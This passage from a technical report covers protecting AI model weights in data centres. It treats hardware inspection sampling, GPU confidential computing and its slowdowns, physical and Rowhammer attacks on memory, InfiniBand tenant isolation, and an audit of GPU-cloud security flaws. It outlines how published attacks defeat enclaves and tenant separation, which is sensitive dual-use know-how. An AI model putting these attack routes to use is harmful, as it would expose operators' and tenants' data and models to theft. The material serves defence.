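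The laboratory can still use attestation to protect the settings. It should order servers with memory-access protections on by default and include those settings in the measured record, so that a server fails attestation if someone switches the protections off. Controls on the DPU's administrators need to be as strict as those on the BMC's.

### How many boards to inspect

Attestation can check the firmware on all 10,000 servers automatically. Looking for altered hardware is much slower, because a technician has to open the server, examine or X-ray the board, and compare it with a known good design. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) warns that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels, so some inspection is worthwhile even for a buyer that no one is targeting.

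The number of checks depends on how many boards someone has altered. If the altered fraction is p and the laboratory inspects n boards at random from a very large delivery, the chance of missing every altered board is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that has to equal 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

If 1% of boards are altered, n is about 298. A delivery of 10,000 boards needs slightly fewer checks, because the technician never inspects the same board twice. If only one of the 10,000 boards is altered, the chance of finding it equals the share of boards inspected, so the laboratory needs 9,500 checks for a 95% chance. The table assumes five technicians who each work 40 hours a week and take an hour per board.

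| Altered boards among 10,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 294 | 1.5 weeks |
| 10 | About 2,590 | 13 weeks |
| 1 | 9,500 | 48 weeks |

These figures also assume that the technician recognises every altered board they inspect. If they recognise only half, the 1% case needs about twice as many checks. If only one board is altered, even inspecting the whole delivery would give a 50% chance of finding it.

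Finding no altered boards in 298 checks is good evidence that fewer than about 1% of the boards are altered, but that could still mean dozens in this delivery. If the laboratory finds even one, it should stop installing boards until it knows how the altered one got there.

Sampling is therefore a good defence against problems that affect many units, such as a faulty production batch or a distributor who mixes in counterfeits. It works even better for flaws in a shared design, where testing one unit can be enough. Thiergart and colleagues use it this way, by having buyers test a sample of accelerators before acceptance to confirm that the server cannot access their memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

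Random checks are a poor defence against a spy who alters one board. A state that wants a model's weights may need only one altered server in the right place, and random checks would very likely miss it. To stop this attacker, the laboratory has to check every device. Attestation does this for firmware. For hardware, the laboratory can inspect every unit in the small group that would be most useful to a spy, such as the management servers and the machines that hold encryption keys. If there are 60 of these, the five technicians would finish in less than two days.

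The laboratory can also make targeting harder by assigning servers to roles at random after delivery, so that a dishonest employee at the supplier cannot know which board will end up near the model weights. Laboratory staff should choose the inspection sample themselves, also after delivery, because a supplier who picks the sample can send its best boards.

### Supply-chain controls when GPUs are scarce

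The SL5 draft adds controls on suppliers to these checks. The laboratory keeps an inventory of suppliers, ranked by how much damage each could do, and assesses them continuously. Suppliers' security terms also apply to their subcontractors, and the laboratory looks into fourth- and fifth-tier suppliers. It buys from approved lists of bidders and manufacturers, inspects critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, and screens outside developers who work on critical components. If it cannot accept the risk of a component, it has a custom version made.

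Most of these controls refer the reader to NIST's general supply-chain guidance and add few details specific to AI. The draft calls for testing a sample of accelerators but doesn't give the sample size, so one laboratory could test three chips and another 3,000, and both could claim to comply. A buyer should write down the attack it wants to detect and use that to work out how many chips to test.

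Some of the controls are also hard to carry out in the current market. Guo and Tomlinson say that intense demand has compressed development cycles and left a concentrated, poorly secured supply chain. The draft calls for several suppliers of critical components where feasible, and allows other safeguards where it is not. A laboratory whose software runs on one maker's GPUs, for example, cannot easily add a second supplier. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which vets chip manufacturers, is generally open to private companies only if they are working on a government contract.

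A supplier with a long waiting list can refuse a laboratory's demands. The laboratory should insist first on those that do not slow the factory down, such as reference measurements, component lists and early notice of flaws. The supplier needs most of this information for its own work. Extra factory inspections and special shipping are more likely to make the laboratory lose its place in the queue, so it may have to request them only for the most sensitive machines.

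Delay is expensive even when the supplier agrees. If an idle $10 billion cluster costs an illustrative $167 million a month, holding everything back for the 1.5-week inspection would cost nearly $60 million, and waiting 48 weeks would cost about $1.8 billion. In practice, the racks arrive over several months, so technicians can inspect one delivery while electricians connect another. Racks waiting for checks can run public models on a separate network, as long as the laboratory restores and checks their firmware before giving them access to protected weights.

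Brokers may offer GPUs sooner than the manufacturer can. The laboratory would be buying hardware with an unknown history, possibly without warranty or firmware support, when it has the least time to inspect it. That might be acceptable for experiments with public models, but saving a few weeks does not justify using hardware whose history nobody can reconstruct later in a cluster that will hold secret weights.

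When a server reaches its rack, staff should check its serial number and identity key against the supplier's records, install the approved firmware and replace the default BMC password. The server should get its disk key only after its first attestation report passes. The contract should make that passing report a condition of acceptance and of the final part of the payment, because a supplier that has been paid in full has much less reason to provide a missing measurement quickly.

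## Protecting data in the accelerators' memory

A server that passes every firmware check still has to decrypt a model's weights before it can use them. Operators routinely encrypt the files on their disks and the traffic on their networks, which protects the weights if someone steals a drive or taps a cable. But a model runs by multiplying and adding its weights, and Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference that these operations need direct access to the numbers. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a large model. The weights therefore stay unencrypted in memory while the model runs, and anyone with administrative control of the server can normally copy them.

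Confidential computing takes that access away from the administrator. In the earlier example of a hospital that uses an AI company's model on a neocloud's servers, it should keep the neocloud from reading the hospital's records or the model's weights. It also helps protect a laboratory that owns its servers, because an intruder with an administrator's password should be unable to read the data in the accelerators' memory.

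### How the GPU keeps the server's owner out

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, set out how NVIDIA's version works. In the hospital example, the steps would be:

1. The neocloud switches the GPU into confidential mode and restarts it. The GPU checks its own firmware and closes the routes through which the server could read its memory.
2. The server's main processor starts a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The server's own operating system never has the key.
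3. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret session key with the GPU.
4. The AI company checks attestation reports from both the main processor and the GPU.
5. If the reports pass, the AI company sends the virtual machine the key that decrypts its weights.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with the session key and puts them in a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that anyone on the server can read. The GPU copies them from there and decrypts them inside its own protected memory.
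7. The GPU runs the model on the readable weights and the hospital's records.
8. The GPU encrypts the answer and returns it through the bounce buffer.

The bounce buffer is necessary because the main processor blocks every device, including the GPU, from the virtual machine's private memory. An administrator who looks in the buffer sees only encrypted data. Each message also carries a tag that only a holder of the session key can compute, so the GPU rejects any altered message. Both ends count the messages, so an attacker can't record a valid one and resend it. When the virtual machine shuts down, the hardware destroys the keys.

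Confidential mode also limits the management controller (BMC) to basic information about the GPU's health. This closes one route to the weights for an intruder who has taken over a BMC. The GPU turns off its debugging port and its performance counters, because the counters could reveal what a customer is running. Confidential mode does not protect availability, because the neocloud can still unplug the server.

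Outsiders can check only part of this design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, found that the server encrypts the contents of certain commands to the GPU but not the bookkeeping data around them. The study calls the system a major step forward but notes that its proprietary components make it hard to analyse.

### From one GPU to a whole rack

A large model needs many GPUs, so the protection has to cover the links between them. NVIDIA's three latest GPU generations differ considerably in how much they protect those links.

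| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | A rack of 72 GPUs |
| NVLink traffic between GPUs | Not encrypted in the 8-GPU mode | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Traffic between GPU and main processor | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | The same, or direct encryption with compatible parts | Direct encryption |
| Main processor required | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV | Intel with TDX or AMD with SEV | NVIDIA's Vera |

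Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV are processor features that create confidential virtual machines. The GPU cannot protect the data in its memory on its own, so a buyer who chooses a main processor without such a feature does not get that protection.

Buyers of Blackwell systems risk getting GPUs that support confidential mode with a processor that doesn't, because NVIDIA sells the GPUs both for Intel and AMD servers and in racks with its own Grace processor. NVIDIA lists confidential computing as supported on its Vera processor but not on Grace. According to a reply in *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, Arm had not finished its confidential computing standard when NVIDIA fixed Grace's design, and NVIDIA did not want to delay the product.

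Hopper's unencrypted NVLink is a smaller problem, because exploiting it requires reading the links inside a server, which takes physical access and skill. But the SL5 draft covers attackers who have both, and it calls for encryption on every link between accelerators, whatever the brand. Thiergart and colleagues also want accelerators to verify one another's identity before exchanging data, without relying on the server to confirm it.

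Vera Rubin comes closest to what a frontier laboratory needs, because one protected environment covers the whole rack. NVIDIA promises "near-native performance" for the encrypted rack, but operators have had little time to test that, since NVIDIA (2026) announced general software support only on 4 November.

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires every GPU in a server running confidential containers to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same virtual machine. A neocloud therefore could not use these containers to split an eight-GPU server among eight customers. It could do so with confidential virtual machines alone, because NVIDIA's release notes announce support for running several on one server, each with its own GPU.

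AMD supplies the main processor in these systems. Google Cloud rents confidential virtual machines that combine H100s with Intel's TDX, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Thiergart and colleagues observe that accelerators differ in what they support, so a buyer considering another maker's accelerators should get written answers for every row of the table above.

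### How much speed it costs

Published slowdowns range from almost nothing to about 40%. Most of the variation comes from the software and the type of work.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran identical jobs with confidential computing on and off, using a server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor. They work for Confidential.ai, so they probably want the technology to look practical, but they published bad results as well as good ones. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives the manufacturer's own figures for the B300. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested a single H100 that had to keep swapping models.

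| Hardware | Model | Requests at once | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 | 34–39% |
| 1 B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
| 4 B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 32 | 1.5% |
| 8 B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | About 3% |
| B300 server, patched software | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 | 1–7.5% |
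| 1 H100, swapping models | Several | Varied | 31–41% |
| 8 B200s, training | 41 billion weights, 16-bit | Not applicable | 12% |

The bottom two rows show the published figures converted to the same measure. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues reported that throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, and Asad and Grunseid reported that each training step took 13% longer with it.

One cause of the slowdown is that the main processor has to send every instruction to the GPU over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that this raised the cost of each submission from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. The delay for each new token (a word or part of one) is therefore roughly

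number of submissions × 12 microseconds.

A common program for running models made about 185 submissions per token, for a predicted delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5, so the model ran a third slower. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence of instructions and submitting it once. In a synthetic test, this cut the time for a confidential step from 2.41 times the normal time to 1.04 times.

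The 34–39% loss in the top row of the table has a different cause. A server normally copies each finished token back from the GPU while the GPU starts on the next one. Confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy, which cut the share of time the GPU was busy from 74% to 57% with 64 requests at once. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker removes nearly all of the loss. When Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026, the main programs for serving models did not yet include the patch as standard, so an operator who switched on confidential mode without it could easily conclude that the loss was too large to accept.

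Software can't remove the performance loss from encrypting NVLink. Encryption reduced bandwidth by 10–18% and made small transfers between GPUs about four times slower, so the total loss depends on how much the GPUs communicate. Dividing MiniMax-M2.7 among four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput. With eight GPUs, the loss also fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% for answers of 2,048, because the communication that adds the most delay happens while the model processes the prompt.

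Confidential mode slows training more because the GPUs constantly exchange results. On the illustrative $10 billion cluster, losing 3% of throughput is like giving up $300 million of hardware, and losing 12% is like giving up $1.2 billion. The slowdown was greater with the smaller number format FP8, where training steps took 24% longer in confidential mode.

Confidential mode also slows model loading. In one test, data reached the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 51.6 without it. At those rates, if eight GPUs each load an eighth of a one-terabyte model, loading takes 36 seconds instead of 2.4. The delay is negligible for a service that loads a model once and runs it all week, but significant for one that changes models for every customer, the case Martínez Ibarra and colleagues tested.

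These tests used at most one server, and the results probably don't extend to a training run across thousands. Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode on Blackwell blocks direct transfers between the memories of GPUs in different servers, which are the purpose of the back-end network. The data has to go through both servers' main processors and their bounce buffers instead. The encrypted path to each GPU carried at most about 10 gigabytes per second, while NVIDIA's network cards for that generation can carry 100 per GPU. None of these studies measured the resulting slowdown, but it could easily be severe enough to rule out confidential training of a frontier model on Blackwell.

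The likely solution is a standard called TDISP, which lets the main processor admit a GPU or network card to the protected environment so that the device no longer needs a bounce buffer. NVIDIA lists TDISP among Vera Rubin's features. TDISP works only if every component on the path supports it, including any switch between the processor and the GPU.

### What a state could still exploit

Thiergart and colleagues find that today's products fall short of SL5 even when they work as designed. One gap they identify is that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, though NVIDIA's exclusion is only partial. Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against "basic physical attacks", such as using a device to read the traffic between processor and GPU, but they exclude "sophisticated physical attacks", which a top-priority state operation could certainly carry out.

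Another gap is that Blackwell relies on the main processor to isolate the GPU's memory and verify the code that runs on it. An attacker who defeats Intel's or AMD's protection may therefore reach the weights without finding a flaw in the GPU. The SL5 draft calls for the accelerator to control its own memory and deny the server access to it, even if the attacker has every privilege on the server. It also calls for each accelerator to keep its keys in a dedicated component that the server cannot read.

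The third risk the draft describes is that an attacker could combine permitted operations to leak data. Suppose a laboratory has approved one program that rearranges data in the GPU's memory and another that returns results to the server. Both are harmless when used as intended, but a compromised server that could choose their order might use them to send out the weights as if they were results. Signing each program separately does not prevent this, because both signatures are valid.

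A laboratory could combine the steps into one large program and have experts verify that the program cannot leak data. This needs no help from the chip's maker, but it makes the software harder to write. Alternatively, the accelerator's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, but the maker would have to build this in.

### Ascend-CC, a design that does not trust the processor

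Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC as a promising way to close the gaps that involve the main processor. Dhar and colleagues published this research design for Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators in 2024. With it, the model's owner does not have to trust the main processor.

In such a design, the owner encrypts the weights for the accelerator itself, and the server only passes them along. The accelerator cuts off the server's access to a region of memory before decrypting anything there. Its firmware checks that the tasks match the sequence the owner approved, and the accelerator then runs them. It encrypts the results before restoring the server's access. A compromised server processor could block delivery of the data, but it would never have the key or access to the decrypted weights.

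The design suits a service that performs the same operations all day. It would be much more awkward for researchers who change their training code several times a day, since someone would have to approve each new sequence. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether any maker will sell SL5-compliant accelerators in time. Ascend-CC is mainly useful to buyers today as a specification to show chip makers.

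### Physical attacks on server memory

Academic researchers soon showed why reliance on the main processor matters. Goodin (2025) explains in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that cloud services, banks and defence contractors all rely on the protected environments that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel sell. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on these environments, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the server, so that the attacker can fit a small device between the main processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50, and the equipment for the other two cost less than about $1,000.

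| Attack | Server memory | Protected environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected data on Intel, defeat of attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Theft of a key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Theft of signing keys, which also undermined attestation of NVIDIA GPUs |

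SGX is an older Intel technology that protects single programs, and SEV-SNP is the current version of AMD's SEV. TEE.fail matters most to AI data centres because it works on DDR5, the memory in recent servers, and on the environments that confidential GPUs depend on. With a stolen signing key, a dishonest neocloud could make an unprotected server look protected without touching the GPU. The AI company would check the reports, find nothing wrong and send its decryption key to a machine whose owner can read everything.

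Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur had listed a higher standard among NVIDIA's goals: a device attached to a server's memory should not be able to leak data or code. NVIDIA depends on the processor makers to meet that goal, and TEE.fail showed within three months that they had not met it.

How serious these attacks are depends on who controls the building. A laboratory with guards, interlocking doors and cameras around its own servers already makes it hard for a stranger to open one, and confidential computing protects it from intruders who arrive over the network. A tenant is in a worse position, because the neocloud it distrusts controls access to the building. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), similarly concluded in October that confidential computing is a significant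 extra layer of defence, but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. The AI company in the hospital example should therefore still ask who can enter the data hall and how the neocloud would notice that someone had opened a server.

The accelerator's own memory is harder to reach because the stacks of memory chips are in the same package as the processor. But the chips hold the weights in readable form, and a state may have the laboratory equipment to open the package. The SL5 draft therefore calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and the memory, not only around the component that stores the keys. An accelerator might detect an intrusion and erase its contents before the attacker can read them.

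Thiergart and colleagues leave the choice of mechanism to each laboratory. If a vibrating pump or a careless technician set off the sensors and caused one accelerator to erase itself, the whole training job would stop and return to its last checkpoint, losing the work done since. A buyer should ask how often the sensors trigger by mistake and whether an accelerator can be used again after it erases itself.

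### GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor

Some attacks on memory need no physical access. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row of memory cells so rapidly that electrical charge leaks from a neighbouring row and flips some of its bits, changing data that the program isn't authorised to modify. Researchers had studied this in ordinary server memory for a decade before they demonstrated it on GPUs. The attacker must be able to run a program on the same GPU as the victim.

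*GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first such bit flips on a GPU, NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The researchers used the flips to make AI models less accurate, which is sabotage rather than theft. NVIDIA recommends switching on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair small errors.

A later paper, *GPUBreach* (2026), demonstrated a more serious attack that used bit flips on GDDR6 cards to read and change anything in the GPU's memory. The researchers then leaked data, altered code without detection and gained higher privileges on the server's main processor. The last step worked even with an IOMMU, hardware meant to restrict which parts of the server's memory a GPU can reach.

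*GPUThor* (September 2026) targeted ECC, the defence NVIDIA recommends. On the A6000, ECC can correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but it gives no such guarantee for three or more. *GPUThor* disturbed the memory much more intensely than earlier attacks had, to exploit cards with ECC on. Operators should still use ECC because it stops weaker attacks and ordinary faults, but they should no longer rely on it to keep tenants apart on these cards.

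All three attacks targeted GDDR6. The H100, B200 and Rubin use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so these results don't establish whether the GPUs in a frontier cluster are vulnerable. *GPUHammer* cites tests on HBM2, an older generation, in which bits flipped after only about 20,000 rapid accesses to a row. It also notes that nobody had studied the newer HBM2e and HBM3, because researchers had no open equipment for testing them.

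Rowhammer is a more immediate concern for the startup that rents 64 GPUs, because a cheap provider might offer workstation cards and divide each one among several customers. Its best protection is a contract that gives it whole GPUs. Encrypted transfers would not help, because Rowhammer changes the data after the GPU has decrypted it. A laboratory with its own cluster can also keep untrusted code, including experiments written by AI agents, off any GPU that holds valuable weights.

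### What to buy and what to set later

A builder who may want confidential computing has to choose compatible hardware now, but can leave it switched off until the need arises.

| Fixed at purchase | Can change later |
|---|---|
| A GPU that supports confidential mode and encrypts its links to other GPUs | Whether confidential mode is on |
| A main processor with TDX, SEV-SNP or an equivalent | Firmware and operating system versions, above the required minimum |
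| TDISP support in the processor, GPUs, network cards and any switches between them | The patches that prevent the 34–39% loss |
| The type of memory and whether it supports ECC | Whether ECC is on |
| Tamper sensors in the accelerator | The checks that a server must pass before it receives a key |
| Enough GPUs to absorb the slowdown | How many GPUs share each copy of the model |

The purchase order should name exact models, because two servers with the same GPU can differ in everything else in the left-hand column. In its *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist*, NVIDIA asks operators to record the exact processor, GPU, network hardware and firmware of each installation. The laboratory can attach the same list to its contract and refuse any substitute that lacks a required protection, such as a network card without TDISP.

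NVIDIA provides a developer version of confidential mode that keeps the encryption on but re-enables the performance counters, so engineers can find out why a program is slow. An engineer could forget to turn it off before a customer's job runs, so operators should check this setting. The laboratory should also have its verifier reject any GPU in this mode before releasing the key to the weights.

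The laboratory should switch confidential mode on for a few racks during acceptance tests, even if it plans to run without it for the first year. It would learn how much the mode slows its own models, and would find any incompatible parts while the supplier still has to replace them.

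## Separating tenants on the networks

Confidential mode protects a tenant's data inside its own servers, but those servers still share switches with other tenants' servers. On a bare-metal cloud, each tenant also has root access to the machines it rents. The provider therefore has to separate its tenants in the network, without relying on anything that runs on a tenant's server. NVIDIA's *Overview* of NICo, its software for managing bare-metal clouds, lists "The machine is untrustworthy" first among the software's design principles.

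### Why a fast network is hard to share

The back-end network uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a program on one server read or write another server's memory if it has the right address and key. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) explains that this suits a trusted scientific cluster better than a public cloud. Anyone who holds the key can use it without logging in. If a key leaks, or a program shares a larger region of memory than intended, another tenant may be able to read or alter the data unnoticed.

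NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* points out that the network card checks the key in hardware, so an attacker with root cannot switch the check off. The card also ties each key to particular connections, so someone who stole a key would have to take over one of those connections to use it. This may not be difficult on Ethernet. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), a design for a programmable network card, cites earlier work in which researchers easily hijacked existing RDMA connections.

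A tenant with root access can also reconfigure the card and send messages that ordinary programs never send. Oracle assumes its tenants will do this. Few operators can avoid the problem by serving a single customer. HPE's Damkroger told Burt that most of the company's supercomputing customers now have several tenants on their machines.

### How a server joins Ethernet and InfiniBand

Oracle built its first large GPU clusters on Ethernet. A server in these clusters cannot use the back-end network until it authenticates through 802.1X, a standard that keeps a switch port closed to ordinary traffic until the device has identified itself. The switch then configures the port for the cluster Oracle has assigned the server to. The computers that make these decisions are on a separate network.

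A program called the subnet manager controls an InfiniBand network. It discovers every device, assigns addresses and configures the switches and network cards. It runs on the network it manages and has to exchange messages with every card, including those in tenants' servers. A malicious tenant could therefore try to impersonate another server, pose as the subnet manager or flood the real one with requests.

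Oracle accepted these risks when it added InfiniBand for its GB200 racks because each switch adds only about 500 nanoseconds of delay. Central control also has security benefits. NVIDIA emphasises that the subnet manager, rather than each server, determines which servers may communicate.

Expertise may matter more than the choice of network design. Oracle found plenty of published advice on securing Ethernet but very little on securing InfiniBand against hostile tenants. Its engineers had to work through undocumented details with the manufacturer and join the InfiniBand Trade Association to read the specifications. A small neocloud may not have the staff for that. It should include the cost of this expertise when it chooses a network, because changing later means replacing the switches.

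### Oracle's InfiniBand design

Oracle divides the network into partitions, one for each tenant's cluster. Every packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit shows whether the sender is a full or limited member. Full members can communicate with every member of the partition, but limited members only with full members.

Every device also belongs to a default partition, which the subnet manager uses to reach it. If tenants' servers were full members of this partition, they could contact one another through it, regardless of how Oracle had divided the rest of the network. Oracle makes them limited members, so they can reach only the subnet manager through it.

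The network card and the switch both enforce the partitions. The card accepts only signed firmware, which stops a tenant from installing a version that doesn't enforce the partitions. If the card fails to block a forbidden packet, the switch drops it and alerts Oracle.

The subnet manager identifies each card by its GUID, a 64-bit hardware number. Oracle found that a tenant with root access can change this number and might use another tenant's GUID to enter that tenant's partition. The subnet manager can detect the duplicate, but it would normally disconnect both cards, so the attacker could still cut off the other tenant.

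Staff at the factory that assembles Oracle's racks record the GUID of every card and switch. Oracle combines these records with the wiring plan to make a file listing which device belongs at each port. When the subnet manager finds the wrong GUID at a port, it closes that port without disconnecting the device that the GUID belongs to.

A tenant could also send false commands to the switches. Oracle gives every device its own 64-bit management key and changes all the keys daily. Devices reject configuration commands that lack the right key. A tenant who made a million guesses a second for a day would have about a one in 200 million chance of finding a device's key. Changing the keys daily helps mainly when one leaks, and because each device has its own key, a leak affects only that device. Oracle says most InfiniBand operators use a single key for the whole network.

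The keys can stop protecting devices when the subnet manager is down. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* recommend a "lease" of 60 seconds. If a device reports a wrong key and the subnet manager doesn't reply within that time, the device stops requiring the key so that a replacement manager can take over after a crash. Oracle guards against this by setting each card's firmware to block subnet-management messages from the tenant's server, and locks that setting with a private key before handing over the server.

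Tenants' servers still need to send some other requests to the subnet manager. Oracle limits how many the manager accepts, from each server and in total, and requires another key for sensitive ones.

| Protection | What it stops | When to do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Partitions enforced in the card and switch | Traffic between tenants | Buy cards that require signed firmware; set partitions as tenants arrive |
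| Limited membership of the default partition | Contact between tenants through the shared partition | A setting, at any time |
| GUIDs checked against a fixed map | A server impersonating another | At the rack factory, or less reliably later |
| A management key for each device, changed daily | False commands to switches and cards | A setting, at any time |
| Blocking management messages at the card | A tenant posing as the subnet manager | Buy cards with a lockable setting; lock it before each handover |
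| Rate limits | Flooding of the subnet manager | A setting, at any time |

Most of these protections are easy to add later because they are lines in a configuration file, though NVIDIA prefers operators to set them before starting the subnet manager. Operators can also make the map of GUIDs later, and NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook* shows how to generate one from a running network. But a map made this way records whatever is connected at the time, including a card with a false GUID. An operator without factory records should make the map while no tenants are on the servers and compare it with the labels on the hardware.

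An operator gives NICo a range of partition numbers to assign, and the software does not support changing the range after configuration. The runbook's example range has about 2,000 of the 32,768 possible numbers, so a provider expecting many tenants should choose a larger range at the start.

Oracle is describing its own service, and its account includes no results from an outside test. It is still the most useful public example for a builder, because it explains which attack each setting is meant to counter.

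### NVIDIA's preset profiles

NVIDIA's InfiniBand management software now lets an administrator apply many of these settings by choosing one of three profiles. NVIDIA says this reduces the work from hours or days to minutes.

| Profile | Intended for | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| General | A single tenant | Basic default settings |
| Bare Metal Cloud | Several tenants | Partitions |
| Secured Bare Metal Cloud | Several tenants who need stronger protection | The full set of random keys, a list of permitted GUIDs, stricter checks on requests and rate limits |

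A provider whose tenants have root access should choose the third profile, even though the second profile's name seems to describe its business. It should also check what the third profile leaves out, because NVIDIA's list for it does not mention the fixed map of GUIDs or the block on management messages at the card. Without the map, a list of permitted GUIDs relies on a number that a tenant with root access may be able to change.

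The announcement describes tenants as "cryptographically and logically separated", but NVIDIA's own security guide contradicts the claim of cryptographic separation. According to the guide, InfiniBand keys are access tokens with no role in encryption. The partitions may still work well as logical separation, but they don't hide data from someone who taps a cable or controls a switch.

The same software can inspect the network's settings and logs, give the network a security score and suggest repairs. This may be more valuable than the profiles, since settings that were right on the first day can change as staff add racks and fix faults.

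### What SemiAnalysis found at 25 providers

SemiAnalysis, a research company that covers chips and data centres, rates GPU clouds. From April to July 2026, its staff tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes the security results.

The providers gave the testers clusters to evaluate, so the testers started with an ordinary customer's access and did not have to break in. They relied only on known flaws, some over three years old, and used public descriptions of them, standard diagnostic tools and help from AI models.

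| What the testers could do | Faults that allowed it |
|---|---|
| See information about other tenants | Open management-controller networks, undivided front-end networks, missing InfiniBand keys, badly configured storage or dashboards |
| Gain root on a shared server | Outdated software that let programs out of containers or virtual machines |
| Read other tenants' data | Internal services open to other tenants or to the internet |
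| Run programs in another tenant's system | Several of these faults together, at one provider |

The exposed customers included banks, telecoms companies, universities and AI laboratories, along with the national intelligence agency of one of the world's ten largest economies.

Two of the cases involved InfiniBand. One provider had created a separate partition for the testers but left the default partition open to them, so they could list 532 hostnames and endpoints, including other customers'. Another provider had made the testers' servers full members of the default partition and had set no management key. The testers could see 80 machines on the network, but their own four servers could not reach one another in a basic connection test. The provider blamed the rush to deliver the cluster. Limited membership, the setting Oracle uses, would have addressed the main fault in both cases.

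Nanos and colleagues told the first provider to delete the default partition key. Oracle and NVIDIA instead keep the default partition, because the subnet manager needs it, and restrict what tenants can do there. A provider should do the same, or ask NVIDIA before deleting the key.

The worst case was at a provider that ran many tenants on one Kubernetes cluster. The testers noticed the names of other tenants' projects. They then found that the cluster's software was more than two years out of date, that the rules meant to block traffic between tenants did not work, and that a control service on every server was reachable from the internet. These faults gave them three possible ways into another tenant's system. They built an attack using one of them in an afternoon and demonstrated it against a second account of their own.

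One of the real tenants on that cluster sold access to AI models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services. An attacker could have read prompts from the tenant's customers and perhaps altered the answers. Some of those customers probably use AI agents that automatically run commands from a model's answer, so the attack could have spread to computers outside the data centre.

SemiAnalysis reported every problem to the provider concerned, and either checked the repair or received written confirmation of it before publishing. The provider used by the intelligence agency took less than a week, while the Kubernetes provider took a few months and needed repeated reminders. When providers were slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis told their customers and investors, which it says always worked.

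The audit is good evidence that basic mistakes are common, but it does not show how common. For most faults, Nanos and colleagues do not say how many providers had them. Their sample consists of companies that agreed to lend a cluster for a rating, and such companies may be more careful than average or more eager for publicity. At least one of the InfiniBand findings seems to date from tests in 2025. SemiAnalysis sells research on this market and benefits from a dramatic story, although the providers' repairs suggest that the faults were real. The tests do not show that any criminal had exploited the faults.

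### When one mistake is enough

Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if a single mistake, such as leaving a known flaw unpatched or getting one setting wrong, can immediately expose another tenant. This test is useful because it is based on the consequences of a mistake, and every provider will make mistakes.

A shared monitoring system at one provider failed to keep tenants' data separate. Each tenant's dashboard displayed only its own servers, but the dashboard's access token could read every tenant's records. The testers used the token to retrieve project names, storage use and GPU activity for all the other tenants.

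Several other providers ran an outdated NVIDIA program that let the testers escape from a container and gain root on the virtual machine beneath it. No other tenant shared that virtual machine, and the testers did not try to escape from it, so they did not gain access to anything belonging to anyone else.

A second boundary makes a complete failure of separation less likely. If two boundaries each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. In practice the failures are often related, because the same overworked team may patch both.

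Oracle's network does not fully pass the test. The card and the switch each enforce partitions, but they get their rules from the same subnet manager, so one wrong entry there would affect both. Oracle regularly compares the subnet manager's records with its own, which limits how long an error can last.

### Choosing the boundary between tenants

A provider can separate tenants in several ways, and it can combine them.

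| Boundary | Main cost to the provider | What one failure exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Containers on a shared server | Very little | The server and every tenant on it |
| Virtual machines on a shared server | Some extra software and administration | The same, if a tenant escapes its virtual machine |
| Whole servers | Unused GPUs, and cleaning between tenants | Other tenants, if the network rules are wrong; the next tenant, if the cleaning misses something |
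| Whole servers with DPU-enforced rules | A DPU in every server, with its own updates | The network rules for that server |
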